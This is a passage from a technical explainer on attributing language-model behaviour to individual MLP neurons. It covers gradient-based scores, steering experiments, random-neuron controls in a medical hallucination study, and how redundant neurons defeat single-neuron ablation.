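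The experimenter scored each neuron by the difference in its activation between the prompts times the gradient, as in attribution patching. The next step was to add the activation differences for the top 100 neurons to the model's activations on the prompt where it had repeated the question:

| Intervention | Change in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Top neurons, last token position | +11.06 |
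| Random neurons | +0.05 |
| Top neurons, differences reversed | −23.13 |
| Top neurons, wrong token position | +0.75 |

The results depend on which neurons are changed, in which direction and at which position. Changing the top 200 neurons shifted the logit difference by 13.44 and made "Well" the most likely next word. The method was less successful on the instruction-tuned version of the model, where changing 1,000 neurons raised the logit difference by only 5.56 from its starting value of −14.38.

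The gap between 11.06 and 0.05 is less surprising than it looks, because choosing neurons by an accurate estimate of their effects is bound to beat random selection. If the effects of Gemma-2-2B's 239,616 MLP neurons were pure noise, normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, the 100 largest positive effects would average about 3.6σ and add up to 360σ. The effects of 100 random neurons would typically add up to about 10σ in either direction. The result is evidence that the estimates were good enough to find neurons with large effects, but not that the 100 neurons form a distinct mechanism.

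Random neurons also tend to have small activation differences, so adding these differences disturbs the model less. Ranking neurons by activation difference alone would better test the gradient's contribution. The same person ran a related experiment on state capitals, in which the summed scores predicted a change of 7.70 and the measured change was 5.71. The first-order estimate was about a third too high, although the neurons it found did move the output in the intended direction.

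Steering can also work with a single neuron. If we multiply a neuron's activation by α, the first-order estimate of the effect is

*F*(α*h*) − *F*(*h*) ≈ (α − 1) · *h* · ∂*F*/∂*h*

Setting α to 0 gives the usual estimate for zero ablation, and setting it to 2 should raise the target by the neuron's score.

Arora and colleagues tried this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they used relevance patching to select 257 neurons, then chose 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of a whole group altered the model's top answer in every case except "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

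The highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group was L23/N8079 (layer 23, neuron 8079). The researchers multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2. This could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", on most of the 50 questions.

This result is more specific than a fall in accuracy, because a random disturbance could produce any wrong answer. It suggests that the neuron helps the model get from a state to its capital. However, the state may just be the model's second most likely answer, and then anything that made the capital less likely would produce it. Scaling other neurons in layer 23 with equally large contributions would test this. The result also supports relevance patching more directly than it supports Input X Gradient, which might have ranked the neuron differently.

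### When random neurons do as well

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found little difference between selected and random neurons. They studied hallucination, here meaning a false answer to a medical question, in three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ranked neurons by how well each one's activation separated correct answers from hallucinated ones, then trained a simple classifier on the top neurons.

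The measure is AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 |
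| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 |

Selection helped mainly for sets of fewer than about 50 neurons, and by 300 the selected and random sets did about equally well. The random control shows that the information is spread widely across the layer. Without that control, the selected neurons might have looked like a special group of hallucination neurons.

Some of this information may be about which dataset a question came from, rather than whether the answer is true. The researchers pooled four datasets with very different hallucination rates. Meditron's rate was 71 percent on one set of exam questions, 74 percent on another, and 5 percent on a set of automatically generated questions about research papers. A classifier could do well on the pooled data by recognizing the dataset, which probably doesn't require specially chosen neurons. When the researchers trained and tested on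 each set of exam questions separately, Meditron's AUROC was only 0.612 and 0.582. Recognizing the dataset can't be the whole explanation, though, because Llama still reached 0.859 and 0.785 on the same two sets.

As the probing experiments on BERT showed, testing whether neurons detect something differs from testing whether they control it. Vankadaru and colleagues therefore also changed the activations and measured how much the model's output shifted. The output shifted by an average of 0.012 for selected neurons and 0.008 for random ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.0002 to 0.0096, which includes zero. Stronger interventions did not reliably change how often the model was correct. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage for targeted steering, though some had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers in the test data,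 too few to detect a modest effect.

This is evidence against the assumption that neurons useful for detection are also useful for control. It is not direct evidence against Input X Gradient, because the researchers selected neurons by activation and by how well they separated the answers, not by gradient. For the intervention, they used the neurons with the largest output-weighted activation relative to the whole MLP's output.

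### Redundant neurons

A neuron can also do no better than a random one because another neuron does the same job. Suppose that

*F* = min(1, *h*₁ + *h*₂)

and both activations are 1. Their sum is 2, so *F* is at its maximum of 1 and a small change in either activation has no effect. Both gradients are 0, and so are both Input X Gradient scores. Zeroing one neuron leaves a sum of 1, so *F* stays at 1. Zeroing both lowers *F* to 0.

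The scores correctly predict the effect of removing each neuron alone, but not the effect of removing both. Ablating the neurons one at a time therefore doesn't reveal the error, as with the OR gate. In the earlier saturation example, ablating the single neuron was enough to show that its score was wrong.

Integrated Gradients can find these neurons if it changes their activations together. As both activations rise from 0 to 1, *F* rises until each reaches 0.5 and then stays flat. The gradient for each neuron is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so each neuron scores 0.5, and the scores add up to the joint effect of 1. If only one neuron's activation changes while the other stays at 1, the gradient is 0 along the whole path and the neuron scores 0.

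The six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an" are a real example of redundancy. To see how they share the work, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the group had passed their causal tests. In the six layers that contain the group, they zeroed all the other MLP neurons except a few always-on ones. They then removed every possible combination of the six and measured the average KL divergence from the normal prediction:

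| Neurons kept from the group | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 has the largest effect on its own, but removing it from the full group changes almost nothing because the others compensate for its removal. The researchers compare this to voting, since the neurons contribute unequally but can partly replace one another's effects. The effects of removing each neuron alone would add up to almost nothing, while removing all six together produces a rise of about 4.5.

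Input X Gradient still found these neurons, although both scores were exactly zero in the two-neuron example. The redundancy in Llama may be less complete, which would leave some gradient for each neuron. The search also selected neurons by their rank within each layer, so their scores didn't have to be large, and it tested them as a group. It could have missed a similar group if the output had been completely flat.

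The random control used 8,000 prompts ending in "an", without zeroing the other neurons. Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged, while removing the group changed the probability of the model's top prediction by an average of 0.42, from a starting average of 0.57.

Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group of six neurons passed the tests for necessity and sufficiency, 99.7 percent ended in the article "an". This suggests that, unlike the units that Qin and colleagues found, the six neurons are not important for predictions in general. The random control alone could not show this.
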